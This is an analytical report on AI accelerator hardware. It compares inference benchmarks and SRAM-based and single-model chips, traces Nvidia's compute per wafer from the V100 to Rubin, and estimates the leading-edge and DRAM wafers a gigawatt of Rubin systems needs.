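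SemiAnalysis is Patel's firm and he co-wrote *InferenceX v2*, so these results do not independently confirm his claim. The benchmark's code is open, but Nvidia supplied hardware and its engineers helped tune the systems. CoreWeave, which rents out Nvidia chips, ran a separate test on DeepSeek R1. Wccftech's *CoreWeave Demonstrates 6X GPU Througput With NVIDIA GB300 NVL72 Vs H100* reports that four GB300s delivered six times as much output per GPU as sixteen H100s. A 20-fold gap is plausible for fast responses from very large models, but CoreWeave's result suggests that the figure should not be applied to all AI work.

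Software changes these ratios too. Ibarra and colleagues examined a claim, based on Blackwell's 2025 software, that Rubin produces ten times as many tokens per megawatt as Blackwell at about 150 tokens per second per user. Compared with GB300 results from July 2026, Rubin produced about twice as many tokens per megawatt at speeds up to 100 tokens per second and four times as many at around 200. Higher peak performance can also bring little benefit at first. The GB300 has 1.5 times the FP4 peak of the original Blackwell chips, but Patel and colleagues measured only 1.1 times the speed.

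Gains in training speed have stayed closer to gains in peak throughput, at least for the previous generation. In the MLPerf training benchmarks, which Dally cites, the H100 was up to 6.7 times as fast as the A100 had been in its first results. Better software had since made the A100 up to 2.5 times as fast as in those results. If both maximums apply to the same test, the new chip accounts for a factor of 2.7, somewhat less than the 3.2-fold rise in dense 16-bit peak throughput.

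### Chips that hold the model in SRAM

Reading data from SRAM on the die is much faster than from HBM, so some chips keep the model's weights there. Nvidia now sells one designed by the start-up Groq, and it buys Groq's chips and has hired most of its engineers. A rack of 256 chips has, in total, 128 gigabytes of SRAM and 315 petaFLOP/s of FP8 compute, according to ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA’s Groq 3 LPU Accelerators for Heterogeneous AI Compute* (2026).

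Each chip therefore provides about 1.2 petaFLOP/s, which matches StorageReview's figure. According to SemiAnalysis, the die is close to the maximum size and is made on Samsung's SF4 process. Its FP8 peak is a little over half that of a B200 die, so a wafer of Groq chips provides roughly half the peak compute of a wafer of B200 dies.

Capacity is a bigger problem. Each Groq die holds half a gigabyte, so a model with a trillion 8-bit parameters would need 2,000 dies, or about 56 wafers at the yields assumed earlier for the B200. The same model fits into the HBM of six B200 packages, whose twelve dies take up a third of a wafer. Nvidia's design reduces the load on the Groq chips by running attention on ordinary GPUs, which hold the record of each conversation.

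In return, users get very fast responses. Nvidia (2026) reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis measured 3,400 tokens per second on Gemma 4 31B, a fairly small model, with 100,000 tokens of context. ServeTheHome notes that GPUs remain more efficient when total output matters more than speed for each user.

Cerebras takes the idea further by making one processor out of an entire wafer. Its WSE-2 has 40 gigabytes of SRAM and a 16-bit peak of 7.5 petaFLOP/s, according to TechInsights' *Cerebras Dives Into WSE Architecture*. A wafer of A100s, from the same 7 nm generation, provides about 10.9 petaFLOP/s. The Cerebras design gives up some arithmetic throughput for better memory access. Each of its multiply-add units can reach 12 kilobytes of data at full speed, compared with 128 bytes on Hopper.

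One clear advantage of these chips when EUV tools and memory are scarce is that their SRAM replaces HBM. But software can give GPUs part of the same speed advantage. SemiAnalysis tested a program called TileRT that compiles a whole model into one continuously running task. Eight B200s reached 340 tokens per second for a single user, 1.9 times the best earlier GPU result on that model. TileRT could serve only one request at a time, but an operator can return the same GPUs to ordinary work when demand changes, which owners of specialised chips cannot do.

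### Chips built for a single model

Taalas, a start-up, builds a model's parameters permanently into the chip. Its HC1 contains Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model with 8 billion parameters. Taalas lists 53 billion transistors on an 815 mm² die, made on TSMC's 6 nm process. That is fewer than seven transistors per parameter, about as many as an SRAM cell uses to store one bit.

Taalas claims over 17,000 tokens per second for each user, and a hands-on test in heise online's *AI inference cast in silicon* reached almost 16,000. The model is heavily compressed, with a mix of 3-bit and 6-bit parameters (Willison 2026, *Taalas serves Llama 3.1 8B at 17,000 tokens/second*).

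SiliconANGLE repeats the company's claim that HC1 is 73 times as fast as Nvidia's H200 at a tenth of the power, but this does not imply 73 times as much arithmetic per wafer. Each token takes about 16 billion operations, one multiplication and one addition per parameter, so 17,000 tokens per second require 272 trillion operations per second. The A100, whose die has a similar size and transistor density, has a dense 16-bit peak of 312 trillion operations per second. An H200 serving many users at once would need only 14% of its FP8 peak to produce 17,000 tokens per second in total. HC1's advantage is delivering this speed to one user, although its total output may be higher if it can serve several users at once.

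Larger models need many such chips. Taalas's chief executive, Ljubisa Bajic, told The Next Platform (2026) that the next generation could hold 20 billion parameters per chip. A trillion-parameter model would then need 50 chips, or about one and a half wafers, far fewer than it would need with SRAM.

Apart from small adjustments, a finished chip can run only the model it was made for. According to SiliconANGLE, switching to a new model requires changing only two of the chip's more than 100 layers, and Taalas needs about two months to prepare the design for manufacturing. The factory then has to make the chips, and the old ones lose their value once customers move to a better model. HC1's model, Llama 3.1 8B, was already 19 months old when Taalas announced the chip. AMD (2026) has agreed to buy Taalas and plans to combine its technology with GPUs, which can run any model. Programmable chips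 can gain value as they age. Patel argues that an H100 was worth more in 2026 than three years earlier, because newer models produce better output on the same hardware and need less computing for each token.

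## Measuring growth from 2017 to 2026

A wafer of Nvidia's Rubin chips, which began shipping in 2026, provides about 16.5 times as much dense 16-bit computing power as a wafer of V100s did in 2017. That is growth of 37% a year. In the shortest number format that Nvidia designed each chip for, computing power per wafer grew about 144-fold, or 74% a year. With other reasonable choices of first and last chip, growth ranges from 28% to 53% a year for 16-bit arithmetic and from 57% to 109% a year for the shortest format.

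### Five generations of Nvidia chips

The table gives the peak dense throughput of each package. It uses the central yields from the H100 calculation (60% of dies and 97% of packages) for every chip, so a wafer provides 35 or 36 working dies.

| Chip and process | Volume shipments | Die area (mm²) | Dies per package | 16-bit teraFLOP/s | Shortest-format teraFLOP/s | 16-bit petaFLOP/s per wafer | Shortest-format petaFLOP/s per wafer |
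| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| V100 (12 nm) | 2017 | 815 | 1 | 125 | 125 (FP16) | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| A100 (N7) | 2020 | 826 | 1 | 312 | 312 (FP16) | 10.9 | 10.9 |
| H100 (4N) | 2023 | 814 | 1 | 989 | 1,979 (FP8) | 34.6 | 69 |
| B200 (4NP) | 2025 | about 800 | 2 | 2,250 | 9,000 (FP4) | 40.5 | 162 |
| Rubin (N3P) | 2026 | about 800 | 2 | 4,000 | 35,000 (FP4) | 72 | 630 |

The V100's peak comes from Nvidia's datasheet (2018), and its die area from Larkin (2018), *NVIDIA Volta Architecture*. The V100 has no sparsity feature, so its peak is dense. Nvidia (2020) lists the A100 at 312 teraFLOP/s dense and 624 with sparsity. The B200 figures come from Smith (2024), *NVIDIA Blackwell Architecture and B200/B100 Accelerators Announced*, which gives dense peaks. The 20 petaFLOP/s that Nvidia advertised at the Blackwell launch included sparsity and applied only to the faster version of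 the chip in GB200 systems.

Nvidia lists Rubin's FP4 performance as 50 petaFLOP/s for inference (running a finished model) and 35 for training. Its footnotes mark the 50 as sparse and the 35 as dense. The table uses 35. The higher figure relies on Rubin's activation sparsity, and Chu, Patel and Nishball (2026), in *Vera Rubin*, report that many engineers doubt this will work well.

The evidence on that has improved a little. At a chip conference later in the year, Nvidia presented benchmark scores for sparse FP4 that were close to the dense scores, according to ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Rack at Hot Chips 2026* (2026). Nvidia chose and ran those tests itself. Using 50 would raise best-format growth from 74% to 81% a year, but it would compare a sparse peak with a dense one.

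Volume shipments can begin well after a launch. TechPowerUp dates the V100's chip to June 2017. The A100 was already in full production when Nvidia announced it, according to TweakTown (2020). Nvidia announced the H100 in March 2022, but it shipped in volume in 2023, according to a presentation in the *NVIDIA GPU Architectures Series*. Nvidia announced Blackwell in March 2024, and Ibarra and colleagues describe the GB200 rack as still in early bring-up in 2025. Rubin racks are now on sale, but Nvidia says production is still ramping up.

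Nvidia has not published the size of its newest dies. Smith expected each Blackwell die to be over 800 mm², and Nvidia says only that they are as large as the exposure field allows. A wafer would fit about 57 dies instead of 62 if each die filled the 858 mm² field. If Rubin's dies were that large, growth since the V100 would be 35% a year instead of 37%.

### How the end points change the growth rate

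| First chip | Last chip | 16-bit growth per year | Shortest-format growth per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| P100 (2016) | Rubin (2026) | 1.53× | 1.90× |
| V100 (2017) | Rubin (2026) | 1.37× | 1.74× |
| V100 (2017) | B200 (2025) | 1.32× | 1.57× |
| V100 (2017) | H100 (2023) | 1.41× | 1.58× |
| A100 (2020) | Rubin (2026) | 1.37× | 1.97× |
| H100 (2023) | Rubin (2026) | 1.28× | 2.09× |

Starting the series one year earlier, with the P100, changes the 16-bit column the most. The P100 had a 610 mm² die (The Next Platform, 2020) and a 16-bit peak of 21 teraFLOP/s (Larkin). At the same yields, a wafer of P100s provides about 1 petaFLOP/s, so the V100 raised compute per wafer about fourfold in one year. Most of that increase was a one-time gain from matrix units, so a series meant to inform forecasts should start with the V100.

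Since the H100, growth in 16-bit arithmetic has slowed to 28% a year, while growth in the shortest format has risen to 109% a year. One could therefore cite the last row of the table to argue either that hardware progress is slowing or that it is accelerating.

A line fitted to the logarithms of the figures for all five chips, from the V100 to Rubin, gives growth of 1.35× a year for 16-bit arithmetic and 1.70× for the shortest format. The fit depends less on any one chip than a comparison of the V100 and Rubin alone. The two methods give similar rates, so 1.3 to 1.4× and about 1.7× a year are fair summaries of the period. However, five points are very few, and all five chips come from one company.

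The choice of dates affects growth rates most over short periods. Using announcement years instead of shipment years raises annual growth between the V100 and the H100 from 41% to 51%, and lowers it between the H100 and Rubin from 28% to 20%. Rates over the full series change less. If Nvidia ships most Rubin chips in 2027 and the series ends that year, the annual rates since the V100 become 1.32× and 1.64×.

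Assuming the same yield for both chips is another simplification. TSMC had refined its 12 nm process for years before the V100, while Rubin's process is newer and its packaging is harder. If 70% of V100 dies worked and only 50% of Rubin dies do, growth in 16-bit computing power per wafer falls from 37% to 32% a year.

Nvidia also sells the same die at different speeds. Smith lists three versions of Blackwell: the B100, which runs at 700 W so that it fits into servers built for the H100; the B200, at 1,000 W; and the GB200, at about 1,200 W. A wafer provides about 32, 40.5 or 45 petaFLOP/s of 16-bit compute, depending on which version its dies go into. A wafer of B100s would thus have delivered 9% less compute than a wafer of H100s despite the newer design, but each die would have used half the power.

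### Growth in 8-bit and 4-bit arithmetic

A fixed-format series can hold any format fixed, and until 2025 the choice made no difference. The A100, H100 and B200 each perform exactly twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones, so compute per wafer rose 3.7-fold from the A100 to the B200 in both formats. (The A100's 8-bit numbers are integers, which the H100 processes at the same speed as FP8.)

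Rubin broke this pattern by performing 17,500 teraFLOP/s in FP8 and 4,000 in 16-bit formats, a ratio of 4.4. Chu and colleagues explain that Nvidia doubled the width of the matrix units only for FP8 and FP4 because it expects most work to move to those formats. From the A100 to Rubin, 8-bit compute per wafer therefore grew by 56% a year, compared with 37% for 16-bit.

The 16-bit rate is a fair measure of progress for any developer up to Blackwell. From Rubin onwards, it is a fair measure only for developers who stay with 16-bit numbers, and it understates the gain for a company that already trains or runs its models in FP8.

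Best-format growth also depends on which formats count. The A100 can multiply 4-bit integers at 1,248 trillion operations per second, four times its 16-bit rate. The table omits this rate because Nvidia built the chip mainly for 16-bit training. Including it would cut annual best-format growth between the A100 and Rubin from 97% to 56%, because the comparison would then start from a 4-bit format in 2020.

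Some best-format growth comes from using chip area that previously served other formats. Blackwell Ultra, the chip in GB300 systems, has the same 208 billion transistors as the B200 and uses the same 4NP manufacturing process, but Nvidia lists 15 petaFLOP/s of dense FP4 for it, compared with 9 for the B200. SemiAnalysis attributes this to Nvidia replacing circuits for longer numbers with more FP4 circuits. A wafer of Blackwell Ultra chips provides 270 petaFLOP/s in FP4, compared with 162 for a wafer of B200s.

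Formats shorter than 4 bits have not extended the series so far. Rubin can store a model's parameters as 3-bit codes, each of which selects one of eight 8-bit values from a small table. These codes save memory and bandwidth, but Ibarra and colleagues report that the multiplication runs at FP8 speed, so peak throughput does not rise.

### What drove each step

The 16-bit gain from one generation to the next is the product of three factors:

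**gain per wafer = gain in transistors per wafer × gain in clock speed × gain in operations per transistor per clock cycle**

The last factor reflects chip design, rising and falling with the share of transistors Nvidia uses for 16-bit arithmetic. Dividing each chip's published peak by its operations per cycle gives a clock speed of 1.53 GHz for the V100, 1.41 GHz for the A100 and 1.83 GHz for the H100. Chu and colleagues give 1.90 GHz for the GB200 version of Blackwell and 2.38 GHz for Rubin. The table therefore uses the GB200 version, whose 16-bit peak is 11% higher than the B200's.

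| Step | 16-bit gain per wafer | Transistors per wafer | Clock speed | Operations per transistor per cycle | Further gain in the shortest format | Power per wafer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| V100 to A100 | 2.5× | 2.57× | 0.92× | 1.05× | 1× | 1.3× |
| A100 to H100 | 3.2× | 1.48× | 1.30× | 1.66× | 2× | 1.75× |
| H100 to GB200 | 1.3× | 1.34× | 1.04× | 0.94× | 2× | 0.9× |
| GB200 to Rubin | 1.6× | 1.62× | 1.25× | 0.79× | 2.2× | 1.5–1.9× |
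| V100 to Rubin | 16.5× | 8.2× | 1.56× | 1.29× | 8.75× | 3.1–4.0× |

On a logarithmic scale, extra transistors account for 75% of the growth in 16-bit computing power over the whole period, clock speed for 16%, and design for 9%. For the shortest number format, the extra gain from 8-bit and 4-bit arithmetic accounts for 44% of the growth, and transistors for 42%.

The step from the V100 to the A100 depended the most on the process node. The move from 12 nm to N7 provided 2.57 times as many transistors, slightly more than the growth in computing power, while the clock speed fell. Nvidia also redesigned the matrix units, and it says an A100 SM performs twice as many 16-bit operations per cycle as a V100 SM. But the new SMs and a nearly sevenfold increase in cache used up the added transistors, so operations per transistor barely changed.

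The A100 could have been faster with higher yields. Nvidia enables only 108 of the 128 SMs on its die, or 84%, compared with 80 of 84, or 95%, on the V100. With 95% enabled, the A100 would have reached about 350 teraFLOP/s. The gain from the V100 to the A100 would then have been 2.8-fold, and the gain from the A100 to the H100 would have been 2.8-fold instead of 3.2-fold. Some of the H100's apparent progress therefore came from the A100 having so many SMs disabled.

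The H100 gained more from design than any other chip in the series. Nvidia divides the chip's improvement over the A100 into 22% more SMs, twice the work per SM in each cycle, a clock about 1.3 times as fast and another doubling from FP8. This breakdown obscures the node's role, because the larger SMs needed more transistors. On the split used here, denser transistors account for about a third of the 16-bit gain, clock speed for a bit under a quarter and design for the rest. The node and a 75% increase in power both helped raise the clock speed.

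Blackwell gained almost nothing from a new node, so its 30% increase in transistors per die came mainly from design. If we count that increase as design, denser processes can account for about 65% of the growth from V100 to Rubin, rather than 75%.

Rubin again benefited from a better manufacturing process, TSMC's N3P, which made room for 1.6 times as many transistors. Clock speed rose by 25%, with much higher power. Operations per transistor fell by a fifth in 16-bit arithmetic, because Nvidia used the new transistors for other purposes, but rose by about 70% in FP8 and FP4. In those two formats, density, clock speed and design all contributed to the gain, much as they did for the H100.

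Two details of the Rubin row are uncertain. Its 224 SMs running at 2.38 GHz should reach about 4.4 petaFLOP/s in 16-bit formats, but Nvidia lists 4, perhaps because it rounded down or assumed a lower clock. Rubin also puts input-output circuits on separate chiplets, which HWCooling expects to use an older process. This frees space for arithmetic on the main dies, so part of Rubin's gain per leading-edge wafer comes from silicon on other wafers.

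Several large cloud companies and AI labs run their GPUs below maximum power to save electricity, which lowers clock speeds and therefore the compute they get from each wafer. Chu and colleagues report that a Rubin rack uses 20% more power in full-power mode than in efficient mode, but its performance rises by much less than 20%.

### Google's and AMD's chips

Other designers got similar gains from the same process changes. Google rates TPU v3, a 16 nm chip from 2018, at 123 teraFLOP/s of 16-bit arithmetic, and TPU v4, a 7 nm chip from 2020, at 275. It gives only upper limits for their die areas, 700 and 600 mm² respectively. If the dies are close to those limits, a wafer holds about 72 TPU v3 dies or 86 TPU v4 dies, and compute per wafer rose by a factor of about 2.7. Nvidia's compute per wafer rose by a factor of 2.5 in the equivalent move from the V100 to the A100.

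AMD moved from the 5 nm family to N3P between its MI300X and MI355X. The dense 16-bit peak per package rose from about 1.3 to about 2.5 petaFLOP/s, a gain of 1.9 times. Both have eight processing dies of similar size, so the gain per wafer of processing dies is roughly the same. Nvidia gained 2.1 times from the H100 to Rubin. Neither ratio counts all the silicon involved, because AMD puts large caches and memory interfaces on separate dies made with an older process, and Nvidia now does the same with some of its links.

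The trend is therefore probably not unique to Nvidia, although two comparisons are limited evidence. A full series isn't possible for Google or Amazon, because the die areas of Google's later TPUs are available only as analysts' estimates and Amazon does not publish die areas for its Trainium chips.

### Cerebras's wafer-sized chips

Cerebras's processors let us check growth without counting dies. Each is a square of 46,225 mm², as much silicon as 57 H100 dies. Kundu, Kaur and colleagues (2025) list the three generations in *A Comparison of the Cerebras Wafer-Scale Integration Technology with NVIDIA GPU-Based Systems*. They call the first generation's process 14 nm, but TSMC calls it 16 nm.

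| Processor | TSMC process | Transistors (trillions) | Cores | SRAM (gigabytes) | Millions of transistors per mm² | Nvidia chip of the same generation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WSE-1 (2019) | 16 nm | 1.2 | 400,000 | 18 | 26 | V100: 26 |
| WSE-2 (2021) | 7 nm | 2.6 | 850,000 | 40 | 56 | A100: 66 |
| WSE-3 (2024) | 5 nm | 4.0 | 900,000 | 44 | 87 | H100: 98 |

Transistors per wafer rose 3.3-fold in five years, or 27% a year. Nvidia's density rose 3.8-fold from the V100 to the H100, or 25% a year between their volume shipments. The two companies design very different chips, so the similar growth rates suggest that the manufacturing process drove most of the increase in density. The SRAM column also shows the halt in memory scaling on a finished product. Capacity more than doubled from 16 to 7 nm, then grew only 10% from 7 to 5 nm.

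Computing power is harder to check. Kundu and colleagues give a peak of 125 petaFLOP/s for the WSE-3 without saying whether the figure is for dense computation. TechInsights gives 7.5 petaFLOP/s for the WSE-2, so the peak would have risen almost 17-fold while the number of cores rose by 6%.

The 125 petaFLOP/s figure for the WSE-3 probably counts operations the chip skips because one input is zero, since the transistor counts suggest a much lower dense throughput. At six transistors per bit, SRAM accounts for about 1.9 trillion of the WSE-2's transistors and 2.1 trillion of the WSE-3's. That leaves 0.7 trillion and 1.9 trillion for everything else, an increase of 2.8 times. If dense throughput rose in proportion, the WSE-3 would reach about 21 petaFLOP/s. A higher clock or wider arithmetic units could raise this rough estimate, but neither could plausibly raise it sixfold.

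At 21 petaFLOP/s, a WSE-3 would provide about 60% as much 16-bit compute as a wafer of H100s. It would be 2.8 times as fast as the WSE-2, compared with a 3.2-fold gain from Nvidia's A100 to its H100. No comparable peak figure is available for the WSE-1, so the Cerebras data can confirm the growth in transistors per wafer but only weakly support the growth in computing power.

The published comparison between Cerebras and Nvidia has a related problem, because it mixes dense and sparse figures. Kundu and colleagues list 32 petaFLOP/s of 16-bit compute for a rack of 32 H100s and 108 for a rack of 24 B200s. That is 1 petaFLOP/s per H100, which is the dense figure, and 4.5 per B200, which is the sparse figure. They list 250 petaFLOP/s for a rack of two Cerebras systems, more than twice the figure for the B200 rack. On dense figures, the B200 rack has 54 petaFLOP/s and the Cerebras rack perhaps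 42, so Nvidia's would be faster.

### Growth per chip and growth per wafer

Most published growth rates are for packaged chips. For the same five Nvidia products, 16-bit performance per package rose 32-fold from the V100 to Rubin, or 47% a year, while performance per wafer rose 37% a year. Rubin's second die accounts for nearly all of the difference. In the shortest number format, performance rose 87% a year per package and 74% a year per wafer.

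Pilz and colleagues found even faster growth. In the leading AI supercomputers that started running between 2019 and early 2025, 16-bit performance per chip grew 1.6× a year (90% confidence interval 1.5 to 1.7). Little of this growth came from adding dies, because the main chips in those systems were the V100, A100 and H100, which each have one die of about the same size.

The choice of dates explains more of the difference. The study records when each supercomputer started running, and V100s were still the most common chip in leading systems from 2019 to 2021. H100s became widespread from 2023. The eightfold gain from the V100 to the H100 took six years measured from each chip's first volume shipments, but only four or five measured between the supercomputers that used them. The shorter period gives growth of 1.5 to 1.7× a year, which matches the study's result. This higher rate describes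 how quickly the best supercomputers caught up with new chips, and it could not continue indefinitely unless the chips themselves improved faster.

Pilz and colleagues also cite a growth rate of 1.38× a year (1.28 to 1.48) for AI chips in general at 16 bits. This is almost the same as the 1.37× per wafer, but partly by coincidence, because the general trend covers many ordinary chips with dies of different sizes and does not adjust for the amount of silicon in a package.

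A forecast based on wafer supply would overstate total computing power by about a third after four years if it used the per-package growth rate of 47% a year instead of 37%. The four-die version of Rubin, which HWCooling describes as cancelled, would have widened the gap between the two rates.

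## Counting the other wafers an AI system needs

The growth rates so far count only the wafers that become accelerator dies. Accelerators also need host processors, switches and network cards, and many of those chips come from leading-edge wafers too. For every 100 wafers of Rubin dies, Rubin systems probably need another 75 to 110 wafers for other logic chips. Including them lowers Rubin's 16-bit compute per wafer from 72 petaFLOP/s to between 34 and 41.

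### The other chips in a Rubin system

Nvidia sells most Rubin chips in racks of 72 packages, and the rack's other chips outnumber them:

| Chip | Job | Number per rack | Process |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vera | Host processor: runs the operating system and feeds data to the GPUs | 36 | 3 nm |
| NVLink 6 switch | Connects the rack's GPUs to each other | 36 | 3 nm |
| ConnectX-9 | Network card: connects GPUs to other racks | 144 | not disclosed |
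| BlueField-4 | Handles storage and outside traffic | up to 18 | mostly 5 nm family |
| HBM base die | Bottom layer of each memory stack | 576 | depends on the memory maker |
| Spectrum-6 or Tomahawk 6 switch | Routes data between racks | outside the rack | 3 nm |
| Optical signal chip | Prepares data for transmission over fibre | mostly outside the rack | 3 nm |

Several chips besides the GPU also moved to 3 nm. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026) reports that Nvidia uses TSMC's N3P process for all of Vera's silicon. The new switches and the fastest optical signal chips moved to 3 nm in the same generation. Converge Digest reports that the previous NVLink switch had 50 billion transistors on the older 4NP process.

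Vera is the largest addition. It has 227 billion transistors, 2.2 times as many as Nvidia's previous CPU, Grace. That is too many for one die, so Nvidia kept the cores together on a full-size die and moved the memory and input-output circuits to five smaller ones (ServeTheHome, *NVIDIA Vera CPU at Hot Chips 2026*, 2026).

Some of the other chips stayed on older processes. Chu and colleagues note that BlueField-4 reuses the Grace die, and many large cloud companies replace BlueField-4 with their own designs. SK Hynix has TSMC make its HBM base dies on a 12 nm-class process, while Samsung makes its own at 4 nm.

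### Patel's wafer bill for a gigawatt

Patel estimates that a gigawatt of Rubin systems takes about 55,000 wafers at 3 nm, 6,000 at 5 nm and 170,000 of DRAM. Published specifications allow a rough check of the 3 nm figure.

Chu and colleagues put a Rubin rack's power at 180 to 220 kilowatts, depending on whether the owner runs it in efficient or full-power mode. A gigawatt therefore runs about 4,500 to 5,600 racks, or 330,000 to 400,000 Rubin packages. At the central yields, a wafer provides 36 working dies, enough for 18 packages. The GPUs' compute dies therefore need only 18,000 to 22,000 wafers, or 33 to 40% of Patel's figure.

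This assumes that the whole gigawatt reaches the racks. If cooling and other equipment use some of it, the rest powers fewer packages and the gap widens. Epoch AI estimates that GPUs use about 40% of an AI data centre's power, in which case the compute dies would need only 10,000 to 12,000 wafers.

The rest of the 3 nm silicon can be estimated in the same way, although Nvidia has published few die sizes:

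| 3 nm chip | Thousands per gigawatt | Wafers per gigawatt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rubin compute dies | 650–800 | 18,000–22,000 |
| Vera processors | 160–200 | 5,300–6,500 |
| NVLink 6 switches | 160–200 | 1,600–5,500 |
| Switches between racks | 15–31 | 400–900 |
| Optical signal chips | 1,300–2,400 | 1,100–4,500 |
| Total | | 26,000–39,000 |

For Vera, the table assumes an 800 mm² core die with the same yield as Rubin's. The yield could be higher, since Nvidia prints 91 cores on each die and needs only 88. At Rubin's transistor density, Vera's smaller dies add about 280 mm² per processor, or up to 1,000 wafers.

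The NVLink switch is a single die, and the range allows for a die size of 400 to 800 mm². The switches between racks add little to the wafer count because each can handle 64 GPU connections. A network needs one of these switches for every 21 GPUs if it has two layers of switches, or one for every 13 if it has three.

The optical chips are the least certain entry in the table. Each GPU can send 1.6 terabits per second to other racks. In a two-layer network, that traffic crosses two fibre links with an optical module at each end, so each GPU needs four modules. In a three-layer network, each GPU needs six. The table uses a guess of 50 to 100 mm² of 3 nm silicon per module. Operators who use copper cables for the shortest links need fewer modules.

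This leaves 16,000 to 29,000 of Patel's 55,000 wafers unexplained. The simplest explanation is low yields early in production. These chips would require 55,000 wafers if about 28 to 42% of dies survived both manufacturing and packaging, instead of the 58% assumed here. Epoch AI's range for the B200 goes as low as 26%, so a yield this low is possible for a new chip, but it should improve as production matures.

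Patel may also assume more GPUs per gigawatt. NVIDIA says its power-management software can let operators fit up to 40% more GPUs within the same power budget by running each one more efficiently. A 40% increase would raise the total to between 37,000 and 55,000 wafers, which could close the gap only if every other entry were also at the top of its range.

Racks without GPUs could add a little more to the wafer count. Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD* describes a 40-rack system. At 50 petaFLOP/s per Rubin package, 60 exaFLOP/s needs about 1,200 packages, which fill only 17 racks. The other 23 hold different equipment. Nvidia's CPU-only racks contain 256 Vera chips each, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia unveils details of new 88-core Vera CPUs* (2026).

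These racks use power that would otherwise go to GPU racks, so their wafers partly replace wafers for GPU racks. If a tenth of the gigawatt goes to processor racks and each Vera, with its memory, draws 500 watts, there is power for 200,000 extra processors, which need about 6,500 wafers. The lost GPU racks would have needed 2,600 to 3,900, so the net increase is around 3,000 wafers.

Chiam and colleagues estimate that 25% of the 437,000 wafers TSMC starts for smartphones at 3 nm in 2026 could instead produce about 0.7 million Rubin GPUs. That is 6.4 GPUs per wafer, within the range of 6.0 to 7.3 that Patel's figures imply. Both estimates come from SemiAnalysis, so their agreement is not independent evidence. If the wafers were used only for the GPUs' own dies, 6.4 per wafer would imply a combined yield of just 21%, so the estimate more likely also includes the processors and switches that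 go with each GPU.

The 5 nm figure of 6,000 wafers is easier to explain. If every rack used BlueField-4, its Grace dies would take 2,300 to 2,800 of those wafers. The rest could supply network cards and Rubin's input-output chiplets, but not all the HBM base dies as well. At about 130 mm² each, the base dies would need 6,500 to 8,000 wafers, so most base dies must come from other processes.

In mature production, a gigawatt therefore looks more likely to need 26,000 to 39,000 wafers at 3 nm than 55,000. Patel's figure may still be right for the first year of Rubin, when yields are lowest.

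### System compute per wafer

System compute per wafer divides the accelerators' combined FLOP/s by all the leading-edge logic wafers in the system:

**system compute per wafer = accelerator FLOP/s ÷ (accelerator wafers + wafers for other leading-edge logic)**

DRAM wafers are excluded because they come from different factories.

A Hopper server needed little silicon beyond its GPUs. Eight H100s shared four NVLink switches, each with 25 billion transistors on the same 4N process as the GPU, according to PC Gamer's *Nvidia's new GPU is so chonk its interconnect is almost the size*. At about 300 mm² each, the switches add 12% to the wafers needed for the GPUs. Many of these servers used Intel processors, which Intel made in its own factories on a process without EUV. Counting the switches, each wafer yielded about 31 petaFLOP/s in 16-bit formats, compared with 35 for the GPUs alone.

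A broader count that includes some server processors and network chips could raise the extra silicon to about 40% and lower the result to 25 petaFLOP/s. Some servers used AMD processors with 5 nm cores, and the network chips of the time were made at 7 nm. The Quantum-2 network switch had 57 billion transistors, slightly more than an A100 (TweakTown, *NVIDIA Quantum-2 InfiniBand switch*), but each switch served more than a dozen GPUs.

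The share of wafers used for chips other than GPUs rose with the GB200 rack, which has 72 two-die GPU packages, 36 Grace processors and 18 NVLink switches. Grace has about 103 billion transistors, so at the B200's density its die is close to full size. The processors add one wafer for every four wafers of GPU dies. Switches and network cards add perhaps another 5 to 25%.

Rubin's other 3 nm chips add 47 to 78% to its accelerator wafers, and Patel's 5 nm wafers add roughly 30% more.

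| Petaflop/s per wafer | H100 (2023) | GB200 (2025) | Rubin (2026) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16-bit, accelerator wafers only | 35 | 45 | 72 |
| 16-bit, all leading-edge logic | 25–31 | 30–35 | 34–41 |
| FP8, accelerator wafers only | 69 | 90 | 315 |
| FP8, all leading-edge logic | 49–62 | 60–69 | 150–180 |

The extra silicon has slowed growth in compute per wafer. From the H100 to Rubin, 16-bit compute per accelerator wafer grew by 28% a year, while system compute per wafer grew by only 4 to 19%. In FP8, the rates were 66% for the accelerators and 34 to 55% for the system. The ranges are wide mostly because of uncertainty about die sizes and about which Hopper-era chips to include.

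Dividing by Patel's full 61,000 logic wafers gives even lower figures for Rubin, 21 to 26 petaFLOP/s in 16-bit formats and 94 to 115 in FP8. These figures are unsuitable for measuring growth because they may reflect early Rubin yields, while the H100 figures assume mature yields.

Much of the slowdown should happen only once. When Nvidia replaced Intel's processors with its own and moved its switches to 3 nm, it shifted demand to TSMC's newest wafers from other factories or older processes. If accelerators' share of the wafers now stays the same, system compute per wafer will grow as fast as compute per accelerator wafer.

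The number of other chips needed per GPU may change. Rubin doubled the number of NVLink switches per rack, and Chu and colleagues say that the bandwidth between GPUs doubles about every 18 months. Chiam and colleagues also expect the number of processors per GPU to rise, because AI agents run ordinary programs as well as models. Extra network chips improve the connections between GPUs, which lets the same GPUs run large models faster. Counting the wafers used for those switches lowers peak FLOP/s per wafer, but that measure doesn't include the gain in speed.

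A forecast has to count the same equipment when it measures wafers and when it measures compute per wafer. The four largest AI chip designers accounted for 12% of advanced wafers in 2025, but that share excludes networking and other rack equipment, as Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) explains. It should therefore be paired with compute per accelerator wafer.

Chiam and colleagues estimate that AI takes just under 60% of TSMC's 3 nm output in 2026 and 86% in 2027. Their estimate includes processors and network chips, so the correct figure to multiply it by is system compute per wafer. Using Rubin's 72 petaFLOP/s instead would overstate the total by a factor of 1.7 to 2.1.

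### Memory's use of wafers and EUV time

DRAM makers compete with TSMC for EUV tools, though not for wafers. Patel estimates that a gigawatt of Rubin needs about 2 million EUV exposures, each covering a whole wafer, and that the 3 nm wafers take 1.1 million of them. Even if each 5 nm wafer needs as many exposures as a 3 nm one, the 5 nm wafers take only 120,000, which leaves about 780,000, or 39% of the total, for DRAM. Each DRAM wafer needs between four and five exposures, compared with 20 for a 3 nm wafer, but a system uses about three times as many DRAM wafers as 3 nm wafers.

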